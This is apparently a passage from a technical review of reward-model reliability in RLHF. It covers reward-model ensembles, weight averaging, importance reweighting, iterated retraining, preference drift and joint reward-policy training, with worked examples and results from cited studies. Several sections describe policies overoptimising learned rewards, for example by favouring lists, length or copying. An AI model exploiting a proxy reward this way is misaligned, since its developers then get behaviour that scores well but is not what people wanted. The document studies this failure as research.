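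Differences in scale between the heads could explain some of the rest. Suppose the heads ranked all responses identically but multiplied the same underlying scores by factors that varied by 20%. A pair with an average margin of 5 would then have a margin variance of 1. Banerjee and colleagues' variances cannot separate such differences in scale from real disagreement. A better test would divide each head's margins by their typical size, or count how often two heads prefer different responses.

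For the same reason, the heads may disagree on Reasoning even though the variance there is low. Xie and colleagues found that Reasoning pairs have unusually close hidden states, which makes all margins small. A variance of 0.09 is a standard deviation of 0.3, which is enough to reverse many margins of 0.2. In a second paper on these heads, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues call the variance of the margins substantial. That is fair for Chat, but whether it is fair for Reasoning depends on how large the margins are.

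Much of the variation may be left over from random initialisation. The learning rate peaked at 0.00001 and then decayed, so Adam could move each of a head's 2,048 parameters by roughly 0.01 in 2,060 steps. Common initialisation methods give such parameters random starting values of about that size.

Differences in score scale cannot explain the disagreement Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive number does not change how it ranks responses, so those models gave their highest scores to different responses.

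### Combining the scores of several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores. Such a group is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ scores:

$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

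The first is the mean and the second is the minimum. The third subtracts the variance, weighted by $\lambda$, as a penalty for disagreement. The table shows all three for four invented responses, with five reward models and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all roughly right | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
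| B: one scores too high | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| C: one scores too low | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 3 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.92 |
| D: all score too high | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single wrong score. The minimum and the penalty avoid that mistake, but they also rank the excellent response C below A. None of the three methods detects the problem with D.

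Taking the minimum score across models only makes sense if their scores have a common zero. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', that model alone determines the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores towards the same zero. Taking the mean does not have this problem, because constant offsets cancel in the difference between two responses' mean scores.

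### How much do ensembles help?

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in the starting values of the head and the order of the data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preference labels and served as the gold reward. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels.

With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-$n$ sampling, all three kinds of ensemble (mean, minimum and variance penalty) improved the final gold reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation even at 12,500 responses per prompt, the largest number sampled, but the mean did overoptimise with noisy labels.

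Results were weaker with PPO, where the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. The two methods still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

This design is favourable to ensembles, since the wrong labels were random and the gold model had no human biases for all five models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got smaller gains. They compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds against ensembles that shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. On Reddit summaries, with 3-billion-parameter models and best-of-$n$ sampling, the selected summaries beat those of the starting policy at these rates:

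- 85.3% for the average single reward model
- 87.3% for the ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds
- 90% for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds

The judge in this comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models. In reinforcement learning, however, further optimisation made the policy worse in more cases according to PaLM 2 than according to the first judge.

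Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean worked as well as the more cautious methods in most settings, while Coste and colleagues found that the mean failed with noisy labels. These results are compatible because the minimum and the penalty help most when individual models make large, isolated errors, which is more likely with small models and many wrong labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious methods did slightly better for the smaller models on Reddit summaries.

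The variance penalty made little difference in Banerjee and colleagues' own tests. They trained 20 heads on a shared 1-billion-parameter backbone, this time fine-tuning the backbone too. They measured the probability that a policy trained on the scores ended up worse than its starting point, according to a gold reward model. Their method, RAPO, subtracts a baseline from the mean score for each prompt and divides the result by the variance, so responses the heads disagree about have little effect on the policy. The table shows the results at the loosest of five limits on how far the policy could move.

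| Policy | Mean score | Mean less variance penalty ($\lambda=0.1$) | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64% | 62% | 5% |

The difference may arise partly because the effect of subtracting a penalty depends on the units of the scores. If the variance is typically 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.1 changes the score by only 0.01. The heads were also weak, with an average accuracy of 58.6% on held-out pairs, so caution was especially valuable. Because the measure is how often a policy gets worse, a method could do well on it without improving the policy much.

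### Why shared errors survive

An ensemble reduces only the part of the error that varies between its members. Suppose each model's error on a response is a shared part $b$ plus an individual part with variance $s^2$, independent across the models. The mean of $k$ models then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{k}.$$

If $b$ is 1 and $s^2$ is 1, going from one model to five reduces the expected squared error from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models never brings it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy's gains on the proxy carry over to the gold reward when the two are close enough on the starting model's responses, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models reduces overoptimisation. But by the formula above, averaging can make the proxy converge to the gold reward only if the models have no shared error.

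Disagreement doesn't reveal the shared part either, because $b$ cancels when the scores are compared. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point and adds that more judges with correlated errors provide more votes but not proportionally more information.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such errors by examining policies trained against their ensembles. About half of the answers from policies trained for helpfulness were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and rejected responses in the human data. Policies trained to summarise Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long and copied much more from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them. In each case, policies trained on single members of the ensemble changed in the same direction.

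The example of accuracy and length suggests why new seeds do not fix this. If every pretrained model represents length more strongly than accuracy, length will have an advantage at the start of every run. The reward models will then all rely on length and agree with each other about responses much longer than any in the training data.

Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement between reward models can identify their mistakes. Their models all started from the same pretrained network, but had differently initialised heads and were trained on different random halves of the data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, and labelling the pairs on which the models disagreed most improved accuracy no more than labelling random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspected that disagreement was a poor guide to error because the models shared a pretrained network, and the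 results of Eisenstein and colleagues support that explanation.

Using different families of language model should give more variety than changing the seed, but it may still not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems by asking four language models from different families whether each solution was correct. The reward was the average of their log probabilities of "Yes", and it was smoother than with one judge. The policy's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average kept rising. The judges were prompted language models, and one was the policy itself, so trained reward models might behave differently.

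### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running an ensemble of five full reward models takes five times as much memory and computation as running one. Averaging the five models' parameters into a single network avoids this extra load. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024 under the name WARM. *UMM-RM* (2025) attributes more reliable scores on unfamiliar inputs to averaging models trained under different conditions.

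For scalar heads on a frozen backbone, averaging parameters gives exactly the same scores as averaging scores. For whole networks it can fail badly. In the example with a score of $abx$, averaging the solutions at 2 and −2 gives a model that scores everything 0. The risk is much lower if all runs start from the same parameters $\theta_0$ and make only small changes $\delta_i$, because then

$$r(\theta_0+\delta_i)\approx r(\theta_0)+\delta_i\cdot\nabla r(\theta_0).$$

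The score is approximately linear in the change in parameters, so averaging the models' parameters gives roughly the average of their scores. *DogeRM* (2024) uses a related method that also relies on a common starting point. It merges a reward model with a fine-tuned language model by averaging their layers.

Weight averaging can also remove some errors more thoroughly than an ensemble does. In the two-layer model, suppose one run out of five memorises an irrelevant feature with $c=2$, which gives it a weight of 4, while the other four give it no weight. Averaging the scores, as an ensemble does, leaves a weight of 0.8, while averaging the parameters gives $c=0.4$ and a weight of 0.16. A feature that all five runs learned with $c=1$ keeps its full weight of 1 under both methods, which is desirable if the feature is accuracy but not if it is a bias towards length.

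Because averaging parameters requires a common starting point, a developer cannot safely average the ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, which combined models with different pretraining seeds. They noted that work on weight averaging had covered only models with the same pretraining. A merged model also gives a single score, so a developer can no longer take the minimum score across models or penalise variance between them.

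Low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable parameters added to a shared backbone, are a compromise between training separate heads and training separate models. Each ensemble member can have its own adapters, so members differ in their hidden states as well as their heads. According to *UMM-RM*, an earlier comparison found such ensembles more effective against overoptimisation than ensembles of separate heads.

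### Do larger reward models disagree as much?

The studies of seed variance described here used reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter models that some developers now train. Eisenstein and colleagues saw no sign of the disagreement disappearing between 220 million and 3 billion parameters, but that is a weak basis for predicting what happens at 70 billion. Larger models may have learned better features in pretraining, which would reduce the influence of the seed. They might also all learn the same biases, in which case closer agreement would not mean more accurate scores.

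Some researchers now repeat training runs for larger reward models. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions that follow written rules, trained its 9-billion-parameter reward models three times in each configuration. Three runs give some protection against mistaking a lucky seed for a better method. To learn how much the seed matters for a policy, a developer would also need to compare which responses the repeated models choose from the policy's own samples, since models with almost identical held-out accuracy can choose different responses.

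## What happens when the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on?

Reward models that give similar scores to responses like those in their training data can give very different scores to other responses. A policy keeps producing such unfamiliar responses during training, so the reward model's scores can become less reliable even if every label it was trained on was correct.

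As the policy trains, its responses change, so the old labels remain correct but become less relevant. When developers collect comparisons of newer responses, the labelled data changes and a different reward model fits it best. People's preferences can also change during the project, which makes some of the old labels wrong.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose responses differ in one feature $x$, such as level of detail, and the true reward is $x-x^2/4$. It peaks at 1 when $x=2$, returns to 0 at $x=4$ and falls to −3 at $x=6$. The reward model is misspecified because it can represent only straight lines.

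A developer fits a line to responses near $x=0$, where the true reward has a slope of 1. The line's error is $x^2/4$, which is 0.01 at $x=0.2$, 1 at $x=2$ and 9 at $x=6$. If the developer freezes this line, the score keeps rising with $x$, so training moves the policy past the true reward's optimum at $x=2$.

Now suppose the developer collects new comparisons after each round and refits the line near the current policy, where the slope is $1-x/2$. If the policy then moves by $k$ times the fitted slope,

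$$x_{t+1}=x_t+k\Big(1-\frac{x_t}{2}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{t+1}-2=\Big(1-\frac k2\Big)(x_t-2).$$

With $k=1$, each round halves the distance to the optimum, moving the policy from 0 to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75. With $k=5$, each round multiplies the distance by −1.5, moving the policy from 0 to 5, −2.5 and then 8.75. Each line is accurate where the developer fitted it, but the policy leaves that region before the next refit. Retraining leads to the optimum only if $k$ is between 0 and 4.

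The KL penalty weight $\beta$ affects $k$. If the policy's values of $x$ are normally distributed with variance $s^2$, and the penalty is measured from the current policy, the optimal policy for a line of slope $a$ has its mean shifted by $as^2/\beta$. So $k=s^2/\beta$, and halving $\beta$ doubles the move between refits.

### How much can the error grow?

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound for any reward model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one, then

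$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\hat r-r^*]\big|\le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The factor $C$ is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each prompt-response pair's new probability to its original one. It equals 1 when the probabilities have not changed. Reward errors on rare training examples can matter a lot if the new policy produces such examples often.

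Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 20% of the prompts used to train the policy, the prompt factor is 2.2 before the policy changes. The KL penalty cannot reduce this factor, because it compares responses to the same prompt.

The bound is too loose to predict the error of a real policy. $C$ is at least $e^{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the new data and the training data. At a divergence of 10, $C$ is at least 148, so the bound is useful only if the reward model's typical training error is below 0.007.

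Scores do not always become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 25,600 samples from a changing policy, its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for another judge built on the same model. The new judge's average reward also never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. These checks required an answer key, which developers usually don't have for helpfulness or tone.

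### Why more old data may not help

In the straight-line example, a million more comparisons near 0 would only confirm that the slope there is 1, but if the policy has moved to 3, the best line has a slope of −0.5. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this argument for reward models in general in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from the old policy, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the new one. More old data brings the trained model closer to $\theta^\circ$. But by definition

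$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^\circ)\ge\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^*),$$

and under misspecification the gap can remain even with unlimited data. The policy then trains on gradients from the wrong reward model.

The argument depends on the reward model being misspecified. A model that could represent $x-x^2/4$ exactly would learn the right curve from enough comparisons near 0, and the same parameters would be best everywhere. A large network may be able to represent the curve almost exactly, but with limited labels its scores far from the data would still depend on the random seed and other details of training.

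### Reweighting old comparisons

The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose is importance weighting. It multiplies the loss on each old pair by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The average weighted loss on old pairs equals the average unweighted loss on new pairs, so the method needs no new labels. But it assumes that people would still give the same label to the same pair.

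Weighting the pairs increases variance, because a few of them can dominate the loss. Suppose the old policy's values of $x$ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new policy differs only in its mean. The table shows how many equally weighted pairs would be about as informative as 100,000 weighted ones, estimated by dividing 100,000 by the average squared weight.

| New mean | Weight if both responses are at the new mean | Effective number of pairs |
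|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 60,700 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 13,500 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 1,110 |
| 2 | 55 | 34 |

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss that is $W$ times the usual one if no weight exceeds $W$. Part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping that part as small as in the usual bound takes $W^2$ times as many pairs, or 100 times as many if $W$ is 10.

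They first tested the method on a problem with two adjustable numbers and a bumpy reward, using a reward model with only four hidden units. With a frozen reward model, the policy's true reward rose and then fell. With the full weights and retraining after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

For language models, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs, and the learned reward model was retrained on these same labels after every 100,000 policy samples. The table shows the percentage of the final policy's responses that the gold model preferred to a reference response. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is from a single run.

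| Task and policy | Standard training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra retraining added about 19% to the running time.

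### How much of the gain came from the weights?

Reweighting probably contributed little to the gain in the language-model runs. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. This kept every weight below 1.003, and even a pair a million times less likely under the new policy had a weight of 0.986. The reward model was therefore retrained on almost the same loss as before.

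After each stage, the method also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training reached 59.6%, and changing only the policy from which the penalty is measured raised this to 67.5%. Resetting only the optimiser and the value function, a network that predicts the policy's expected score, gave 60.0%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

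Retraining the reward model may account for the remaining few points, but three runs of the full method differed from each other by about as much. Even if retraining did produce the gain, it may not have come from the importance weights, because a newly trained reward model can have different errors from the old one. Retraining with all weights equal would help distinguish these explanations. The two-number problem, where the weights were not flattened, is better evidence that importance weighting works.

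Retraining more often made the results worse, which seems to conflict with the straight-line example. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because they reset the value function each time, and it stayed inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 samples. With shorter stages, a larger share of the policy's training uses these poor estimates.

### Collecting new labels in rounds

Importance weighting cannot supply comparisons of responses the old policy almost never produced, but developers can collect them by sampling pairs from the latest policy and labelling them. They can then retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting for instruction-following. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model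 7 billion. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

They varied three choices:

- **Data:** train the reward model on the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample from every round.
- **Reward function:** use the newest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all the reward models so far, or a single model with their averaged weights.
- **Policy start:** begin each round from the original fine-tuned model, from the last policy, or from weights partway between the last round's starting point and its final policy.

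Keeping all the comparisons and restarting the policy from the original model worked best. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive at that KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

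Average scores showed only part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold rewards to the same mean and spread, then compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

Using only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample also helped, but less than keeping all the data. Each round added labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, so by the fourth round a reward model trained on all the data had about four times as many comparisons, which probably explains much of its advantage. Training on all the data took more computation but no extra labelling, since the same labels had already been collected for every method.

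Combining several 70-million-parameter reward models brought little benefit over using only the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the mean or the minimum of their scores worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods approached the results of training on all the data.

Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Their average gold reward rose at first, but they overoptimised again in the second round, and the average never exceeded zero in the third or fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, so further training had fewer alternatives to select from. Starting each round from a point between the original starting policy and the latest policy improved the average in every round, but the most severely overoptimised runs still did not recover.

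### Why pooling and restarting can stabilise training

The straight-line example suggests why the two best choices work well together. The next table again uses $k=5$. With pooled comparisons, the fitted slope is the average of the slopes at all the policy's positions so far. A restarted policy starts every round at 0.

| Policy start | Comparisons | Policy's position over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
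| Last policy | Newest | 0, 5, −2.5, 8.75, −8.13 |
| Last policy | All | 0, 5, 3.75, 1.46, 0.08 |
| Original | Newest | 0, 5, −7.5, 23.75, −54.4 |
| Original | All | 0, 5, −1.25, 1.88, 1.48 |

Pooling stops the swings from growing, because one extreme round cannot determine the whole slope. With restarts as well, the policy settles at 1.43, short of the optimum at 2, because each round has to repeat the progress of earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues also note that restarting limits how far the policy can improve.

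The value of $k$ is deliberately large here. In the real experiment, restarting with only the newest comparisons improved on the first round and did not diverge.

Wolf and colleagues connect this to a theorem about performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they later train on. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. They warn that PPO can violate the last condition, because a slightly different reward model may lead to a very different policy.

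Sensitivity may also explain why Ackermann and colleagues could continue from the latest policy without the failures that Wolf and colleagues saw. Ackermann and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of at least 0.05, compared with 0.0001, and had far more labelled pairs, so their policies had probably moved less far from good behaviour by the end of each stage. Continuing from the latest policy looks reasonable if its gold reward is still rising, but if it has already overoptimised, training should go back to an earlier version.

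### Should the reward model keep its old weights?

Wolf and colleagues started every reward model from the same base network, so their experiment does not show whether continuing to train the previous reward model would work better. If only the head is trained, a continued head keeps its old values in directions that the new pairs do not cover. This preserves both useful learning and errors from earlier rounds.

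A reward model that continues training from the previous round's weights may need fewer updates than one restarted from the base network, but with a small step size it lags behind as the policy changes. If the developer pools the data across rounds and trains for one epoch in each, then after four rounds the continued model has trained on the first round's labels four times, which increases the risk of memorising the wrong ones. A model restarted from the base network each round has trained on them only once.

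A sensible experiment would train both versions on the same pooled data and test them on fresh comparisons from the latest and earlier policies. Some methods, such as those in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), instead adapt the reward model throughout policy training.

### Reward models that fail a fresh policy

A reward model repeatedly refitted near one policy may be useless for training another. When the policy in the straight-line example reaches the optimum at 2, the newest fitted line is flat. This is accurate near 2 but gives no guidance to a new policy that starts at 0. A line fitted at 5 has a slope of −1.5 and would move the new policy away from the optimum.

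McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found such relearning failures in simulated control tasks. They trained a reward model on comparisons of short movement clips from a policy that was learning at the same time. They then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from random starting parameters.

In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, the researchers varied the original policy's training from 1 to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. They trained ten reward models for each setting and five new policies on each reward model, so the pattern does not depend on a single run.

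The likely reason is that a policy that trained longer between rounds of data collection produced mostly clips of good movements, so the comparisons contained little information about how to get from bad movements to good ones. The original policy no longer needed that information, but a new policy did. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same effect of training length in a simpler task.

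In that simpler task, a policy earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The data rarely covered the other room, where individual reward models sometimes gave very high scores by mistake. Some new policies went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging the scores of five reward models reduced these errors, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original one.

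Language-model policies usually start from a competent model, so they may need less guidance about very poor behaviour than a randomly initialised robot policy. The risk still matters when a developer reuses a reward model for a new base model, whose responses may differ in style and typical mistakes. Keeping comparisons from early rounds would reduce this risk, and training a small fresh policy would test whether the reward model works for policies other than the one it was trained alongside.

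### When people's preferences change

The discussion so far assumes that the old labels are still correct. If people's preferences change, training on more old data can move the reward model further from what people now prefer. Importance weighting will not fix this, because it changes only how much each label counts under the new policy, not the label itself.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, reduce the influence of old labels according to their age:

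$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(m_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of label $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a dataset has the same number of labels at each of 100 time steps, and every preference is reversed in the last 20. With equal weights, 20% of the labels match the current preferences, so the reward model learns the old ones. With $\gamma=0.95$, the labels from the last 20 steps carry 65% of the total weight, so the model learns the current preferences.

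Discounting loses useful information if preferences have not changed. With $\gamma=0.95$, 100 steps of data contain only about as much information as 39 equally weighted steps. The theory of Son and colleagues, which assumes fixed features, calls for a smaller $\gamma$ when the variation budget, an upper limit on the total change in the best parameters over time, is larger. Their bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, whereas standard bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound would therefore take 16 times as many labels instead of four.

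A test of discounting used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward model. To simulate a sudden change in preferences, one existing reward model labelled the older pairs and another labelled the newer ones. Discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 percentage points when the change came late and affected most pairs, but made little difference when it affected 70% of pairs or fewer. When preferences stayed the same, discounting matched ordinary training, despite giving less weight to most of the data.

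Experiments on gradual change shifted survey answers from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped. All of this drift was artificial, so the results do not show how quickly real users' preferences change.

In a real project, the responses, the labellers and their preferences may all change at the same time. A developer can check for preference drift by asking current labellers to relabel a random sample of old pairs, along with some recent pairs to measure ordinary disagreement. If they mostly agree with the old labels, discarding those labels wastes useful data, and new comparisons should focus on the latest policy's responses. If many labels have reversed, the developer should discount or replace old ones, starting with the topics where opinions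 have changed most.

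## Can the reward model and the policy be trained at the same time?

When developers retrain the reward model in separate rounds, its scores become less accurate as the policy changes during each round. Updating both models together would avoid the wait for the next retraining, but the gradient steps can converge, circle or diverge depending on how the two objectives are related.

### Shared and opposed objectives

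In preference learning, neither the reward model nor the policy does better when the other fails. The policy influences the reward model only by supplying the responses that people compare. The reward model has to predict people's choices, and it can do so equally well whether those responses are good or bad.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour instead of from comparisons. In its adversarial form, developers train the reward model to distinguish the policy's responses from the expert's, and train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores as the expert's. These objectives are opposed because the reward model's loss rises as the policy's responses become harder to distinguish from the expert's.

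### Joint updates with preference labels

The straight-line example shows what happens when the objectives are not opposed. The true reward is $x-x^2/4$, which peaks at $x=2$, and the reward model is a line with slope $a$. Now both update at every step:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta_r\Big(1-\frac{x_t}{2}-a_t\Big),\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta_p\,a_t.$$

The reward model moves a fraction $\eta_r$ of the way towards the correct slope at the policy's current position, and the policy moves along the reward model's current slope with step size $\eta_p$. The pair converges to the optimum if $\eta_r$ is at most 1 and $\eta_p$ is below 2. The oscillations don't grow because the labels always pull the slope towards a definite value.

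Even if training converges, the policy can be bad before it does. The table shows three runs that start at $x=0$ with the correct slope of 1.

| Policy step $\eta_p$ | Reward model step $\eta_r$ | Farthest position reached | True reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −2.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

In the first run, the reward model still gives a positive slope long after the policy has passed the optimum. The policy eventually returns, but stopping after eight steps would leave a policy much worse than the initial one. Training the reward model faster or the policy more slowly prevents most of this overshoot.

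### The smallest opposed case

For the adversarial case, let $x$ be how much longer the policy's responses are than the expert's, and let $y$ be the weight that the reward model puts on length. The policy tries to raise $xy$ and the reward model tries to lower it. If both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same moment,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

At the equilibrium both are zero: the lengths match and the reward model ignores length. But squaring and adding the two updates gives

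$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. When responses are too long, the reward model starts to penalise length. The policy then shortens them until they are too short, the reward model starts to favour length, and the next cycle is wider than the last. A smaller step size slows the growth but never stops it.

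With alternating updates, the reward model's update uses the policy's new position instead of its old one. This keeps the cycles bounded for any step size below 2, but does not shrink them.

Convergence requires damping, a pull of strength $m$ that draws each parameter back towards zero:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(y_t-mx_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta(x_t+my_t).$$

With simultaneous steps, each update now multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{(1-\eta m)^2+\eta^2}$. This is below 1 only if

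$$\eta<\frac{2m}{1+m^2},$$

which is about 0.2 for $m=0.1$. The table shows the distance after 100 steps, as a multiple of the starting distance.

| Step size | No damping | Damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 74 | 4.6 |

In a real run, weight decay damps the reward model and the KL penalty damps the policy. But the KL penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point, which is usually not the expert's behaviour. If the starting policy has an excess length of $p$, the damped updates settle at $x=m^2p/(1+m^2)$, which is about 1% of $p$ when $m$ is 0.1. Raising $m$ to 1 would allow step sizes of almost 1, but the policy would stop halfway between its starting point and the expert.

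Unequal step sizes also speed up convergence. With $m=0.1$ and equal steps, halving the distance takes about 139 updates at the best step size. If the reward model's steps are ten times as large as the policy's, it takes about 46.

### Reward learning above, policy optimisation below

Theorists usually treat joint training as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\min_\phi\;F(\phi,\pi^*_\phi)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi^*_\phi=\arg\max_\pi J(\phi,\pi).$$

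The upper level chooses the reward model's parameters $\phi$, and the lower level finds the policy $\pi^*_\phi$ that scores best under them. In the preference version, $J$ is the expected score and $F$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs generated by $\pi^*_\phi$.

Because $F$ depends on the best policy for the current scores, an upper-level gradient is accurate only when the policy is close to the best one. A nested-loop algorithm ensures this by training the policy almost to convergence before each reward update. A single-loop algorithm updates both models at every iteration but takes smaller steps for the reward model, so the policy can stay close to the best one as the scores change. This is called a two-timescale method.

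The reward model moved faster in the earlier examples. Training can also work when the policy moves faster, provided the slower model moves little enough for the faster one to follow. When the straight-line policy restarted from 0 each round with $k=5$, refitting the line completely to the newest comparisons made the policy's swings grow. If the line moves only 30% of the way to the new fit each time, its slope converges to 0.29 and the policy to 1.43 within a few updates. That is the best position for the policy once the KL penalty is counted.

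The upper-level gradient has two parts. The first is the ordinary gradient of the loss on the current pairs. The second accounts for how a change in the reward model's scores would change the pairs the policy generates. Most practical methods that alternate between training the two models use only the first part.

Including the other part is not obviously desirable when $F$ is the Bradley–Terry loss. Even a reward model that predicts agreement rates perfectly has an average loss of 0.58 on pairs where 73% of people agree, and 0.20 where 95% agree. The full objective therefore favours scores that lead the policy to write pairs with high agreement, which are easier to predict but need not contain better responses.

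### What the convergence results prove

Computing the second part of the gradient directly requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the lower-level objective, which takes too much computation to estimate for a large policy. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Hessian by training two policies. The first maximises the score alone, and the second maximises the score minus $w$ times the upper-level loss, where $w$ is a small weight. The reward update adds a correction to the ordinary gradient that raises the scores of the second policy's responses and lowers those of the first policy's responses, in proportion to $1/w$. This shifts the scores towards behaviour that also reduces the upper-level loss.

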